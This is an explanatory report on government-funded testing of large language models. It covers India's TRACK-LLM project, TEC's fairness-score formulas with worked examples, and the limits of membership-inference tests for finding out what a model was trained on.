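# Government-funded tests for governing large language models: what they can and cannot establish

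## What do governments test when they test a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Developers train the model on a large amount of human writing, and companies and public agencies use it to build products such as chatbots, tutoring programs and medical information services. Governments in Asia, Europe and North America now pay for tests of these models and products. Some want to learn what the technology can do, while others want evidence for deciding whether to allow a product on the market. The tests mainly assess three things: how open a developer is about the data behind the model, whether the model gives accurate information about the place where people use it, and how much harm its use could cause.

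### How a model comes to answer a question

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on general-purpose AI, describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect text, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In pre-training, they run the text through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units with connections of adjustable strength. When the network predicts wrongly, the training algorithm changes those strengths, which engineers call weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, as in mathematics. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of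 millions of dollars.

Nobody in this process writes rules for how the model should answer a given question. An inspector of ordinary software can, at least in principle, read the code that handles a case. A language model's weights are billions of numbers, and an inspector cannot tell from reading them how the model will answer a question about vaccines, so the practical way to find out is to ask the model. The weights also don't include a list of the texts used to train it.

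One difficulty in questioning a model is that it can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how the software picks. Above zero, it picks at random, favoring more probable tokens, so a second run may pick a different word early on and produce a quite different answer. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, which should give the same answer every time.

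In practice, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Chips round their numbers, and the sum of many rounded numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, which in turn depends on what other prompts the chip is processing. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Beyond Reproducibility*, using four models small enough to run on a single chip and hardware from NVIDIA and Huawei. They ran general-knowledge questions alongside one to fifteen others and recorded the changes in token probabilities. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved, and the pattern was much the same in all four models. Another user's query on the same chip can therefore change the answer when two continuations have similar probabilities, but the answer is stable when one continuation is nearly certain.

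A single answer is weak evidence. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a certain prompt 2% of the time. A tester who tries the prompt fifty times still has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no dangerous reply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that testers run several trials per question and state a margin of uncertainty. It also recommends recording which company hosted the model, since the same model can have materially different capabilities on different hosts.

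### The model and the application

Most people use language models only through applications. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is an application that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. An application may also have standing instructions, a link to an organisation's own documents, and a filter that blocks harmful text. Changing any of these parts can change the answers even if the model stays the same.

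Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham's *TRACK-LLM* page describes a testing framework that the Indian university is developing with a government engineering centre. It gives the example of one model used in both a writing assistant and a health-information assistant. Suppose the model invents a plausible detail in one answer out of a hundred. Someone using the writing assistant is reviewing a draft and can delete the detail, or keep it if the draft is fiction. In the health assistant, the detail may be a dose, and the reader probably cannot tell that it is wrong and may act on it. The risk differs even though the error rate is the same, because the consequences, and the chance that somebody catches the mistake, depend on the application and the people who use it. The application can also lower the risk, so a health service that answers only from vetted leaflets and passes hard cases to a nurse may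 well be safer than you would expect from the model's own score.

Public testers now want both the model and the system around it examined. The British government's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (CDDO, 2025) separates testing a whole system, including its infrastructure and interfaces, from evaluating the model inside it, and asks departments to do both. In Singapore, AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) calls for shifting effort from the safety of models to the reliability of complete applications. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) would also examine the developer's computing hardware and governance, arguing that risk arises from how these interact with the software. That seems right for risks such as the theft of model weights, which prompting the model would not reveal, but it is a lot to ask of a programme whose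 budget covers only a set of test questions.

### Three things to find out

Training-data transparency is the extent to which outsiders can learn and check what data a developer used. It depends mostly on what the developer discloses, and a model's answers offer only indirect evidence of it.

Contextual knowledge means a model's knowledge of the language, law, institutions and customs of a place, and whether the model applies it. A model may have this knowledge but fail to apply it. For example, it may correctly name the authority that hears tenancy disputes in Kerala when a tester asks directly, but give the procedure for London to a tenant who writes in Malayalam.

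Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Some risk tests check for insulting or biased output under ordinary use. Others are capability evaluations, in which testers try to get the model to do something dangerous, such as breaking into computer systems, as well as it can, to learn what a determined person could get it to do.

Official lists of what to test in language models differ. AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023) proposed testing at least five attributes before launch: bias, factuality, toxicity, robustness and data governance. In December 2025, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, approved a standard for assessing these models. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* lists its main dimensions as functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and real-world applicability.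 A model could do well on all six while its developer kept the training data secret, so knowing only that a government has tested a model doesn't tell a reader much.

### Methods

The most common test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The scorer may be an algorithm that compares each answer with a reference answer, a person, or a second language model. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat and put the same questions to every model, which makes them good for comparison. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on them in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends benchmarks especially where time, expertise or money is short, and acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. A model whose training data contained the questions may score higher than its ability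 warrants, so some testers keep a private question bank and draw a sample from it for each test.

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately look for inputs that make a model fail. Finding one proves that the model can fail, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the result depends on the testers' skill and how long they search. Red teaming also gives a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter failures, since testers choose prompts that are likely to cause them.

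Document review means reading the developer's records of where the training data came from, how staff filtered it, and what the company's own tests found. It provides more direct evidence about the training data than any test of the model's answers can, provided the records are complete and accurate.

In a field trial, people use an application under conditions close to real use. NIST tried this with language models in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that the programme combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers. Field trials can catch failures that depend on what users do with an answer. They need people's time as well as computing power, so a tester can run far fewer trials than benchmark questions.

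### How much a tester may see

The results these methods can produce depend on how much access evaluators have. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades arrangements that give evaluators deeper access. The grades are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, but they can be used for other tests too.

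| Access to the model | What the tester can do | Gain and limit |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only | Use the released chatbot or paid interface | Shows what users get; filters may hide what the model can do, and usage limits keep samples small |
| Black-box, before release | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the filters off | Can find failures before the public does; no sample covers the range of possible inputs |
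| Grey-box | See token probabilities and some internal states, and train the model further on chosen data | Gives more accurate estimates and brings out hidden behaviour; may expose trade secrets |
| White-box | Inspect and alter the model's internal states, and retrain it freely | Allows the most accurate evaluation; carries the greatest security risk |

Charnock and colleagues grade information about training data on a separate scale. At the low end, the developer names the topics and websites it excluded. At the high end, it gives the composition of the dataset in figures, describes how staff selected and filtered the material, and lets testers run controlled searches in it. A high grade on one scale does not guarantee a high grade on the other. Some developers publish a model's weights, for example, so a government can download the entire model but may still not know what data it was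 trained on.

The time available also limits what evaluators can test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had about a week. In a week, a team can run tests it already has but usually lacks time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

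### From a legal aim to a decision

A compliance test needs five parts: a legal or policy aim, a measurable property that stands for the aim, a test of that property, a pass mark, and a decision that follows from the result. For example, a health ministry might want its chatbot not to mislead patients. A computer cannot directly count misleading answers, so officials choose to measure the share of answers that agree with national treatment guidelines. Testers write 500 questions and use a language model to grade the chatbot's answers. The ministry sets the pass mark at 95% and releases the chatbot if it reaches that mark.

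Choosing which property to test for a given aim already takes a good deal of judgement. An answer can agree with the guidelines and still mislead, for example by omitting the one warning that matters to a pregnant patient. A test has construct validity, a term from psychology and the social sciences, if it measures the property it is named after. *Position* (2025) argues that evaluators of generative AI face the same problem as social scientists, because the concepts they want to measure are abstract and often contested. It separates the broad background concept from the explicit definition a tester adopts, and both from the instrument and its readings. People who disagree about a score may really disagree about the definition.

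Test builders must also decide, among other things, which questions to ask, in which languages, and who marks the answers. The International Network warns that automating the marking tends to favour properties that a machine can score easily over the ones the tester cares about. It advises checking a model's marks against those of human markers on a representative sample.

Someone also has to choose the pass mark, because the data don't determine that it should be 95%. If the 500 questions are a random sample of what patients ask, the margin of error for a score of 95% is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about two percentage points either way, so chatbots that score 94% and 96% may be equally good. A chatbot that scores 95% also gets 25 answers wrong, and its score is the same whether those answers concern clinic opening hours or drug doses. A ministry worried about doses would do better to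 score them separately, or to look at the worst answers instead of the average. Cut-offs can seem more objective than they are when software applies them. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a manual for a Singaporean testing tool, shows the software converting a score into a grade from A to E, but somebody had to choose the boundaries between the grades.

Even a sound score is not enough to settle the decision. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an employer whose software accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. The employer takes a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence and rejects the applicant. An accurate forecast doesn't show that the applicant lacks diligence or that the rejection is justified, and each of those claims needs its own evidence. The paper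 therefore argues that a test is valid only for a stated claim and use. There may be good evidence that a program detects diabetic eye disease in photographs, but a clinic needs more evidence before basing referrals on it. The ministry also needs more than a score, because whether to launch depends partly on where patients get their information now and on who will be there to correct a bad answer.

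Testing requires less judgement only in the middle of the process, when testers run the questions and count the results. Governments have also found it easiest to agree on this stage. The International Network's guidance covers choosing objectives and selecting and running evaluations, but it expressly leaves out the interpretation of results, so it doesn't give regulators a pass mark.

### Four uses of a public test

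The purpose of a test determines how much of the chain a government has to build. ARIA is a research tool, and the purpose of its pilot was to learn how to measure. Five organisations took part, and NIST published the pilot report in November 2025. A research test doesn't need a pass mark, and if it is badly designed, the researchers lose some time.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, gives companies voluntary guidelines for testing their own applications. Each company sets its own threshold and makes its own decision.

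In a published comparison, a public body runs the same test on several models and posts the scores, as Taiwan does with its rankings of language models. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* does the same for AI more broadly. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data the developers have never seen and posts the results online. The first tasks concern quantum devices, genomics and video, with language planned for later. NIST states that scores should not be expected to carry over to new data and that a result is not an endorsement, though buyers may still read a high ranking as one.

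A test can also be a condition of market access, as in China's filing system, where providers of public chatbots must show test results before launch. In that case, all five links carry legal weight. A developer who fails loses access to the market, and so has a strong incentive to train for the test and dispute the result. Policymakers must also decide how much testing to require. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), which announces research by the Commission's staff, acknowledges that deciding how much testing is enough "is not straightforward", even where the law requires developers to assess their models.

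A test designed for one of these uses may not suit another. A regulator that adopts a research benchmark has to set a pass mark and be able to defend it when a company objects. India has not yet decided which use TRACK-LLM will serve, and Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham cautions against treating it as certification unless the government announces that role.

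## What is India's TRACK-LLM framework meant to test?

TRACK-LLM began as a proposal for research funding under the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme to build up India's AI industry. The Indian cabinet approved the mission in March 2024. One of its seven parts, Safe & Trusted AI, pays for tools and guidelines for responsible use of the technology. IndiaAI, the body that runs the mission, invited proposals for such tools and received more than 2,000 from universities, companies and civil-society groups. A committee chose eight, including TRACK-LLM, and the electronics and IT ministry announced them in October 2024.

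The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, lists each project's aim in one sentence. TRACK-LLM is meant to identify and address gaps in existing frameworks for testing "downstream" uses of language models, meaning the applications that organisations build on them. The list does not specify the frameworks or the gaps. Other projects include a method for making a generative model forget chosen material, work on bias in medical systems, and a toolkit for involving citizens in audits of algorithms.

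*Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's answer to a parliamentary question, lists ₹20.46 crore for Safe & Trusted AI out of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million), or about 0.2%. Computing capacity gets 44%. The ministry gave no figure for TRACK-LLM alone. The Press Information Bureau (2025) reported that a second call drew more than 400 proposals and added five projects. If the whole Safe & Trusted AI allocation were split evenly among thirteen projects, each would get about ₹1.6 crore, less than 200,000 US dollars. That could pay for a small research team, but hardly for panels of human markers in many Indian languages.

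Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham's partner is the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications. In February 2024, some weeks before the cabinet approved the mission, the two agreed to work together on trustworthy AI, mainly on bias and fairness. TEC is a partner in three of the eight original projects. It writes national standards for telecommunications and related technology, and has already turned fairness into a standard with formulas. A method from TRACK-LLM could also become a standard, though neither partner has announced such a plan.

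### Five dimensions and what they leave open

TRACK stands for transparency, risk assessment, context and knowledge. Press reports in August 2026, based on information the government had given parliament, added traceability. Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham defines each of the five in about a sentence. The example of a chatbot that a state government might run to answer questions about old-age pensions shows how much these definitions leave open.

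Traceability concerns whether people can examine and track an application's operation, inputs, outputs or "decision pathways". If a widow complained that the chatbot wrongly told her she was not eligible, an investigator would need the exact question and answer, the version of the model, the standing instructions in force that day, and any documents the software looked up. A feasible test of record-keeping would be to draw 100 old conversations at random and count how many an investigator can reconstruct in full. The meaning of "decision pathways" is less clear. It could mean a log of the steps the software took, or the computation inside the model, which no log records in readable form. The chatbot's explanation of its own answer is also generated text and may not match that computation. The definition also doesn't specify who may see the records or how long the operator must keep them.

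Amrita gives two definitions of transparency that call for different tests. The first is whether enough information about the system's operation, capabilities and limitations is available, which a tester could check against a list of documents. The second is how well the relevant people can understand that information. To test this, the tester would have to show it to pensioners and clerks and ask them, for instance, whether the chatbot can see a pensioner's file. A dense technical report might do well on availability but badly on understanding. Neither definition mentions training data, so an application could score well on transparency even if its developer kept that data secret.

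Amrita defines risk assessment as the systematic identification and assessment of risks from using a model in a particular environment. It is unclear whether testers would check that the pension department had done this or would estimate the risk themselves. A department can write a thorough assessment of a dangerous chatbot, so checking that the assessment was done would not show that the chatbot is safe. To estimate the risk, testers would need to know the share of answers that could cost a pensioner money, the size of the loss, and the chance that a clerk catches the mistake. Amrita has not published a list of harms, a scale of severity or an acceptable level of risk. Its examples of applications also include autonomous agents, and an agent that submits the pension claim itself can do damage that a tester would miss by reading only its answers.

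Contextual understanding means appropriately considering the context in which someone requests, interprets or applies information. That context might include earlier parts of the conversation, the user's age or the state they live in, or the fact that people will treat the answer as official. A tester could write pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as whether the applicant lives in Kerala or Bihar. The answer should change where the two states' rules differ and otherwise stay the same. Testers would have to write such pairs for every scheme and language. Amrita points to India's linguistic diversity but does not specify which languages the tests will cover or who will decide what counts as appropriate.

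Knowledge validation concerns whether the application gives people reliable information. The obvious method is to break each answer into factual claims and check them against a reference. For pensions, the reference is the government order in force, so the main difficulty is keeping it up to date. In medicine, experts may disagree, so the choice of reference partly determines the score. The framework also needs a rule for scoring refusals. Suppose one chatbot answers half the questions, all correctly, while another answers every question and gets 90% right. The first scores higher if only the answers given are counted (100% to 90%), but lower if all questions are counted (50% to 90%).

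The dimensions also overlap. If the chatbot gives an applicant in Kerala the income limit for Bihar, the answer fails on context and knowledge, and it adds to the risk. A framework that added up scores for the five dimensions could count the same mistake three times. Amrita has not said whether it will calculate a total score or how it would weight each dimension.

Amrita lists the project as under development and promises documents, tools and publications as they become available. More than two years after the selection, neither partner appears to have published a method, a score or a pass mark. The university warns that its examples from health, finance and education do not mean anyone has validated TRACK-LLM for those sectors.

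### How TEC turned fairness into a number

TEC's fairness standard is probably the best guide to how the work might continue. Avinash Agarwal, the TEC official who signed the agreement with Amrita, published the formulas with two co-authors in January 2022. TEC introduced the standard, number 57050, on July 7, 2023, according to OpenGov Asia (2024). In October 2024, IndiaAI chose to fund software for applying it, and a paper describing the software appeared in January 2026. Going from formulas to working software took four years, even though researchers already had several ways of measuring fairness.

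*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes the standard's three steps. First, the developer fills in a questionnaire about the risk of bias from the data, the model and other parts of the system. The second step is to choose fairness metrics and set thresholds beyond which a difference between groups counts as unfair. Much of the judgement therefore comes in these two steps, before any testing. The last step, testing, combines a review of the development process, calculation of the metrics, and trials of particular scenarios.

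The formulas are easiest to follow with a program that predicts whether a loan applicant is a good credit risk. Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, trained such a program on a public set of German credit records and compared men with women on five metrics. Two of the metrics describe the training data: the difference between the shares of women and men with a "good risk" label, and the ratio of those shares. The other three describe the program's decisions on separate test records. They are the gap in true positive rates (the share of good risks that the program rates as good), the gap in false positive rates (the share of bad risks that it rates as good), and the average of the two gaps. Equal treatment gives a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. The Bias Index measures how far the metrics lie from these ideal values for one protected attribute,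 such as sex:

BIᵢ = √( Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ − M′ⱼ)² / n )

Here Mᵢⱼ is the value of metric j for attribute i, M′ⱼ is its ideal value, and n is the number of metrics. The Fairness Score combines the indexes of all m attributes:

FS = 1 − √( Σᵢ BIᵢ² / m )

A system counts as fair if it scores 0.9 or more, because the authors chose a tolerance of 10% either way. They mention an American employment guideline that allows 20%, and they suggest a narrower or wider band depending on the use. These are the results for the German records before and after the authors rebalanced the training data between the sexes:

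| Metric | Ideal | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in "good risk" labels | 0 | −0.0854 | 0 |
| Ratio of "good risk" labels | 1 | 0.8816 | 1 |
| Gap in true positive rates | 0 | 0.0679 | −0.0890 |
| Gap in false positive rates | 0 | 0.1333 | 0.1670 |
| Average of the two gaps (opposite sign) | 0 | −0.1006 | −0.0390 |
| Fairness Score | 1 | 0.8963 | 0.9136 |

With the original data, the squared distances from the ideal values add up to 0.0538. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a Bias Index of 0.1037. Sex is the only attribute, so the Fairness Score is 1 − 0.1037 = 0.8963, which is just short of the pass mark, but the system passes with the rebalanced data.

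But the program's decisions did not become fairer in any simple sense. The gaps in true and false positive rates both grew, and their average shrank only because one of them changed direction, so they partly cancel out. The score rose because rebalancing sets the two training-data metrics to their ideal values by construction. If you apply the formula to the three decision metrics alone, the score falls from 0.896 to 0.888, and the system fails both times. The procedure lets an auditor skip the training-data metrics when a developer refuses to share the data, so the same program could pass with the data and fail without it. The test also used only 15% of the German dataset's 1,000 records, so different decisions on a handful of people could move the score across 0.9.

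Combining metrics also causes problems elsewhere. With three protected attributes, a system can have a Bias Index of 0.17 for one of them, above the 0.1 limit, and still reach an overall score of 0.9 if the other two show no bias. In an insurance dataset, Agarwal and colleagues found no significant bias between men and women, but the system failed with a score of 0.888. The favourable outcome was rare, at roughly 14% for men and 10% for women, so a gap of about three percentage points produced a ratio of 0.75.

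Still, the standard requires testers to state their attributes, metrics and tolerance, so outsiders can find such problems by redoing the calculations. They can't yet do this for TRACK-LLM because its published dimensions contain nothing to recalculate.

Software can change the meaning of a formula, as Nishpaksh, the tool that IndiaAI funded for the fairness standard, does. It takes the user through a questionnaire, computes the metrics with margins of error, and produces a report for certification. But for M′, *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) replaces the ideal values with those of a baseline model trained to be fair. The paper tests the tool on American court records, with models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It describes the baseline as closest to parity, but in its results the baseline is further from parity on all five metrics than a model trained on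 race-sensitive features without fairness constraints. Measured against perfect parity, the Bias Index would be 0.38 for the baseline and 0.18 for the other model. Measured against the baseline, it would be 0 and 0.20. The columns may be mislabelled, but two programs built for the same standard could still rank these models in opposite orders.

### From tables to free text

The fairness standard covers tabular data and supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers. IIIT Delhi, which developed Nishpaksh with TEC, gives the same limits for the tool. Each row of the credit data contains a person's recorded sex, a favourable or unfavourable decision, and a label to compare the decision with. The metrics count these entries.

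The pension chatbot's conversations have no such columns. Many users never mention their sex or caste, though their spelling or dialect may hint at it. An answer may be correct but leave out the deadline for an appeal, so testers can't just mark it favourable or unfavourable. The conversations usually have no label for the right answer either, and the chatbot may answer the same question differently another day.

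A tester can still apply the formulas to a language model by restricting it to answers that fit in a table. For instance, a model could receive 1,000 loan applications under men's names and the same 1,000 under women's names, and reply only yes or no. If it approves 620 of the men's and 580 of the women's, the approval rates differ by 0.04 and their ratio is 0.94. The result applies to that yes-or-no task, though, and is weak evidence about the advice the model gives women in open conversation. Scoring open answers with a second model would bring that model's own biases into the Fairness Score.

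*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) suggests several ways to extend the standard. One group of methods uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. The Word Embedding Association Test checks whether "engineer" is closer to "he" than to "she", and a related test does the same for whole sentences. Another method compares the probabilities a model gives to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Testers could also swap the gendered words in a set of questions and see whether accuracy changes, or have the model write freely and use another program to classify the tone towards each group.

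Anyone with access to a chatbot can run the tests that swap words in a question, but the tests of embeddings and probabilities need at least grey-box access. An association between "engineer" and "he" is only indirect evidence that an application treats women badly. Agarwal and colleagues report no experiments with the methods and propose no thresholds or rule for combining the results into a Fairness Score. Most of their examples concern gender. Tests for caste and region, which Prakash and colleagues single out as sources of bias in Indian data, would need new word lists and test sentences in each language.

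Work on extending the standard to language models was under way in 2025, according to Agarwal and Nene, and TEC was also drafting a standard for the robustness of AI in telecom networks. TRACK-LLM may be harder to develop than a fairness test, because fairness has a natural ideal value: equal treatment gives a difference of zero. Contextual understanding has no such value, so testers would have to agree on the right answer to each question before they could measure how far a model's answer was from it.

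### What Indian policy asks of testing

Agarwal and Nene divide AI governance into five layers: law, standards, assessment procedures, tools and metrics, and certification. For fairness, India has the three middle layers, at least for tabular data. In 2025 it had no law specific to AI, and certification was at an early stage, with proposals for university laboratories to run voluntary fairness tests. TRACK-LLM would mainly supply procedures and perhaps tools. Someone would still have to decide who must use them and what happens to an application that does badly.

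The government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely largely on existing law and voluntary measures and set no score that a language model must reach. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, which the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented to parliament in March 2026, lists TRACK-LLM among the eight projects. Committee members had asked the ministry how it would keep people with little digital experience from believing false AI output. The ministry mentioned labelling requirements, digital literacy programmes, new detection tools and the Safe & Trusted AI projects, including governance testing. Officials thus count testing among the remedies for misinformation, although TRACK-LLM has no published test of whether an answer is true.

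PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* lists the committee's main recommendations, which cover data centres, AI courses, faster changes to the rules on harmful online content, age limits for some platforms, and the possibility of a comprehensive law against misuse. None of those listed concerns testing models before release.

India may still adopt binding rules. In *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (IANS, July 2026), S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, calls for "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow" but warns against stifling innovation. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) reports that on October 30 the telecom regulator released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems. TEC writes standards for telecommunications, so a TEC test may well gain regulatory force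 in that sector first, although a test of network software would not settle how to judge a pension chatbot.

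## Can a test reveal what a model was trained on?

TRACK-LLM's definitions of transparency leave out training data, and the developers of most commercial models keep theirs secret. A government may want to know whether a company used patient records, a newspaper's archive or the questions in a public benchmark. It can require the company to publish a summary of its data or open its records. It can also test the model, because training on a text changes the weights. Testers look for traces of the text by measuring how well the model predicts it or by trying to make the model reproduce it. An author can also plant a marker in a text before publishing it and test the model for the marker later.

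### Testing a single text

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tested it on classification models built with commercial services from companies such as Google and Amazon. They showed that such models can reveal whether a particular record, such as a hospital discharge, was in the training data.

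With a language model, the tester starts from the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. The tester feeds in the text and records the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Training lowers a model's loss on the training texts, so a low loss on a text suggests that the developer used it. But the loss is also low for any text that is easy to predict, such as a standard licence notice. The tester therefore scores each text by subtracting the model's loss from the loss of a reference model that never saw the text, and flags every text with a score above some threshold. Suppose a newspaper article has a loss of 2.0 in the model under test and 2.3 in the reference model, while a licence notice has a loss of 0.6 in both. The article scores 0.3 and the notice scores 0, although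 the notice has the lower loss.

This requires token probabilities, so a tester who can only read a chatbot's answers can't do it. A good reference model is even harder to get. Ideally it would be the same model trained on the same data without the one text, and training it could cost as much as training the original. Some methods don't need a reference model. Min-K%, for example, uses only the least probable tokens, so that predictable phrases don't count. Another method compares the loss with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

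### Why early results looked too good

To find out how often a membership test is right, researchers need some texts that the developer used in training and some that it did not. The WikiMIA dataset contains Wikipedia pages about events, and treats pages from before 2017 as used and pages from after January 1, 2023 as unused. The best published test caught 43.2% of the used pages while wrongly flagging 5% of the unused ones.

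Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, sorted the same pages without querying any model. A program that looked only at the dates mentioned on a page identified 52.3% of the used pages, and one that looked at the words on the page identified 94.7%. Simple programs like these beat the best published test on all eight datasets the researchers studied. For research papers from the arXiv repository, it was enough to check whether a paper cited anything from 2022 or later. Even papers from consecutive months differed. Those from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain either "GPT-4" or a tag used for submissions to a conference with a deadline that month.

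These results show that the datasets were bad, but the membership tests might still have been picking up real traces of training. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, checked this by replacing WikiMIA's older pages with Wikipedia passages that the developer had kept out of training. Since the model had now trained on neither set, a sound test should have found no difference. Min-K% still ranked a passage from the older set above one from the newer set about 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking). When the used and unused passages came from the same period, it ranked the used passage higher only about 50% of the time.

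In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the two sets more cleanly. Developers feed training data to a model in random order and save copies of the model along the way. Wang and colleagues took a copy saved partway through training and counted text the model had already been trained on as used and text that came later as unused. Programs that never queried the model could not tell the two sets apart. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (weights), none of six published membership tests had an AUC significantly above 0.5, the level of chance.

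### How good the best tests are

Stronger tests use many reference models. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each test used 128, some trained with a given text and some without it, to learn what loss to expect in each case. When the model under test was trained on each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. The test was more accurate when texts were repeated in training. For one small model, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers halved the training data and trained on it twice.

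*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2026 that gives a clearer idea of how much evidence a single text leaves behind. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's data and training recipe. They repeated a late stage of its training, on 50 billion tokens, but replaced some of the material with documents of their own. They had matched these documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and chose one from each pair at random to include. The institute's own training run, identical except for the replaced material, gave them a better reference model than any real auditor has.

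The analysis centres on 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. The researchers inserted one document from each pair into the training data, once. In 85% of the pairs, the inserted document became more predictable relative to the reference model than its partner did, and the AUC was 0.767. But when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of the unused documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the used ones. A refinement that allows for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8%. Tests without a reference model caught at most 1.6%, compared with 1% for random guessing.

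With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of full research papers. Repetition had an even larger effect. The test caught 6% of research papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, although the groups of repeated papers had only about a hundred pairs each. A membership test is therefore more likely to detect a famous text that many websites have copied than a private letter that appears online once. Leading commercial models are far larger than OLMo 2 1B, so these rates may not apply to them.

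### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 candidate texts, and the developer trained the model on 100 of them. The auditor's test catches 5% of the texts used in training and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 5 of the 100 used texts and 9 of the 900 unused texts. Only 5 of the 14 flagged texts, or about 36%, were used in training, and the test misses the other 95 used texts.

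In general, if the developer used a share π of the candidates, the share of alarms that are right is

TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR is the true-positive rate (5% here) and FPR the false-positive rate (1%). With the 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues measured, 79% of alarms are right if the developer used half the candidates, 17% if it used one in twenty, and 0.8% if it used one in five hundred. An auditor usually doesn't know π, since the purpose of the audit is to find out what the developer used. So a flagged text may be a good reason to ask the developer a question, but it's poor grounds for a fine.

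### Why nobody outside can know the false-positive rate

The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the false-positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that for a commercial model this is impossible. The rate is the probability that the test would flag a text x if the developer had trained the model without it:

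FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S ], for models f trained on the data without x

Here T is the test's score and S is the range of scores that triggers an alarm. Measuring this directly means training the model again, perhaps many times, without x. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the data and couldn't afford the training. Testers therefore run the test on other texts they know were unused, and assume that x would have scored similarly if it had been unused too.

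The assumption is safe only if the other texts are certain to be outside the training data and are otherwise just like x. Texts written after the model's training differ from x in date, which was the problem with WikiMIA. A tester can reduce this difference by comparing texts from just before and just after the official cut-off date. But the developer may have collected texts from that source a year before the cut-off, in which case neither group was in the training data. Some developers also add later data without changing the official date, so the model may have been trained on texts from after it.

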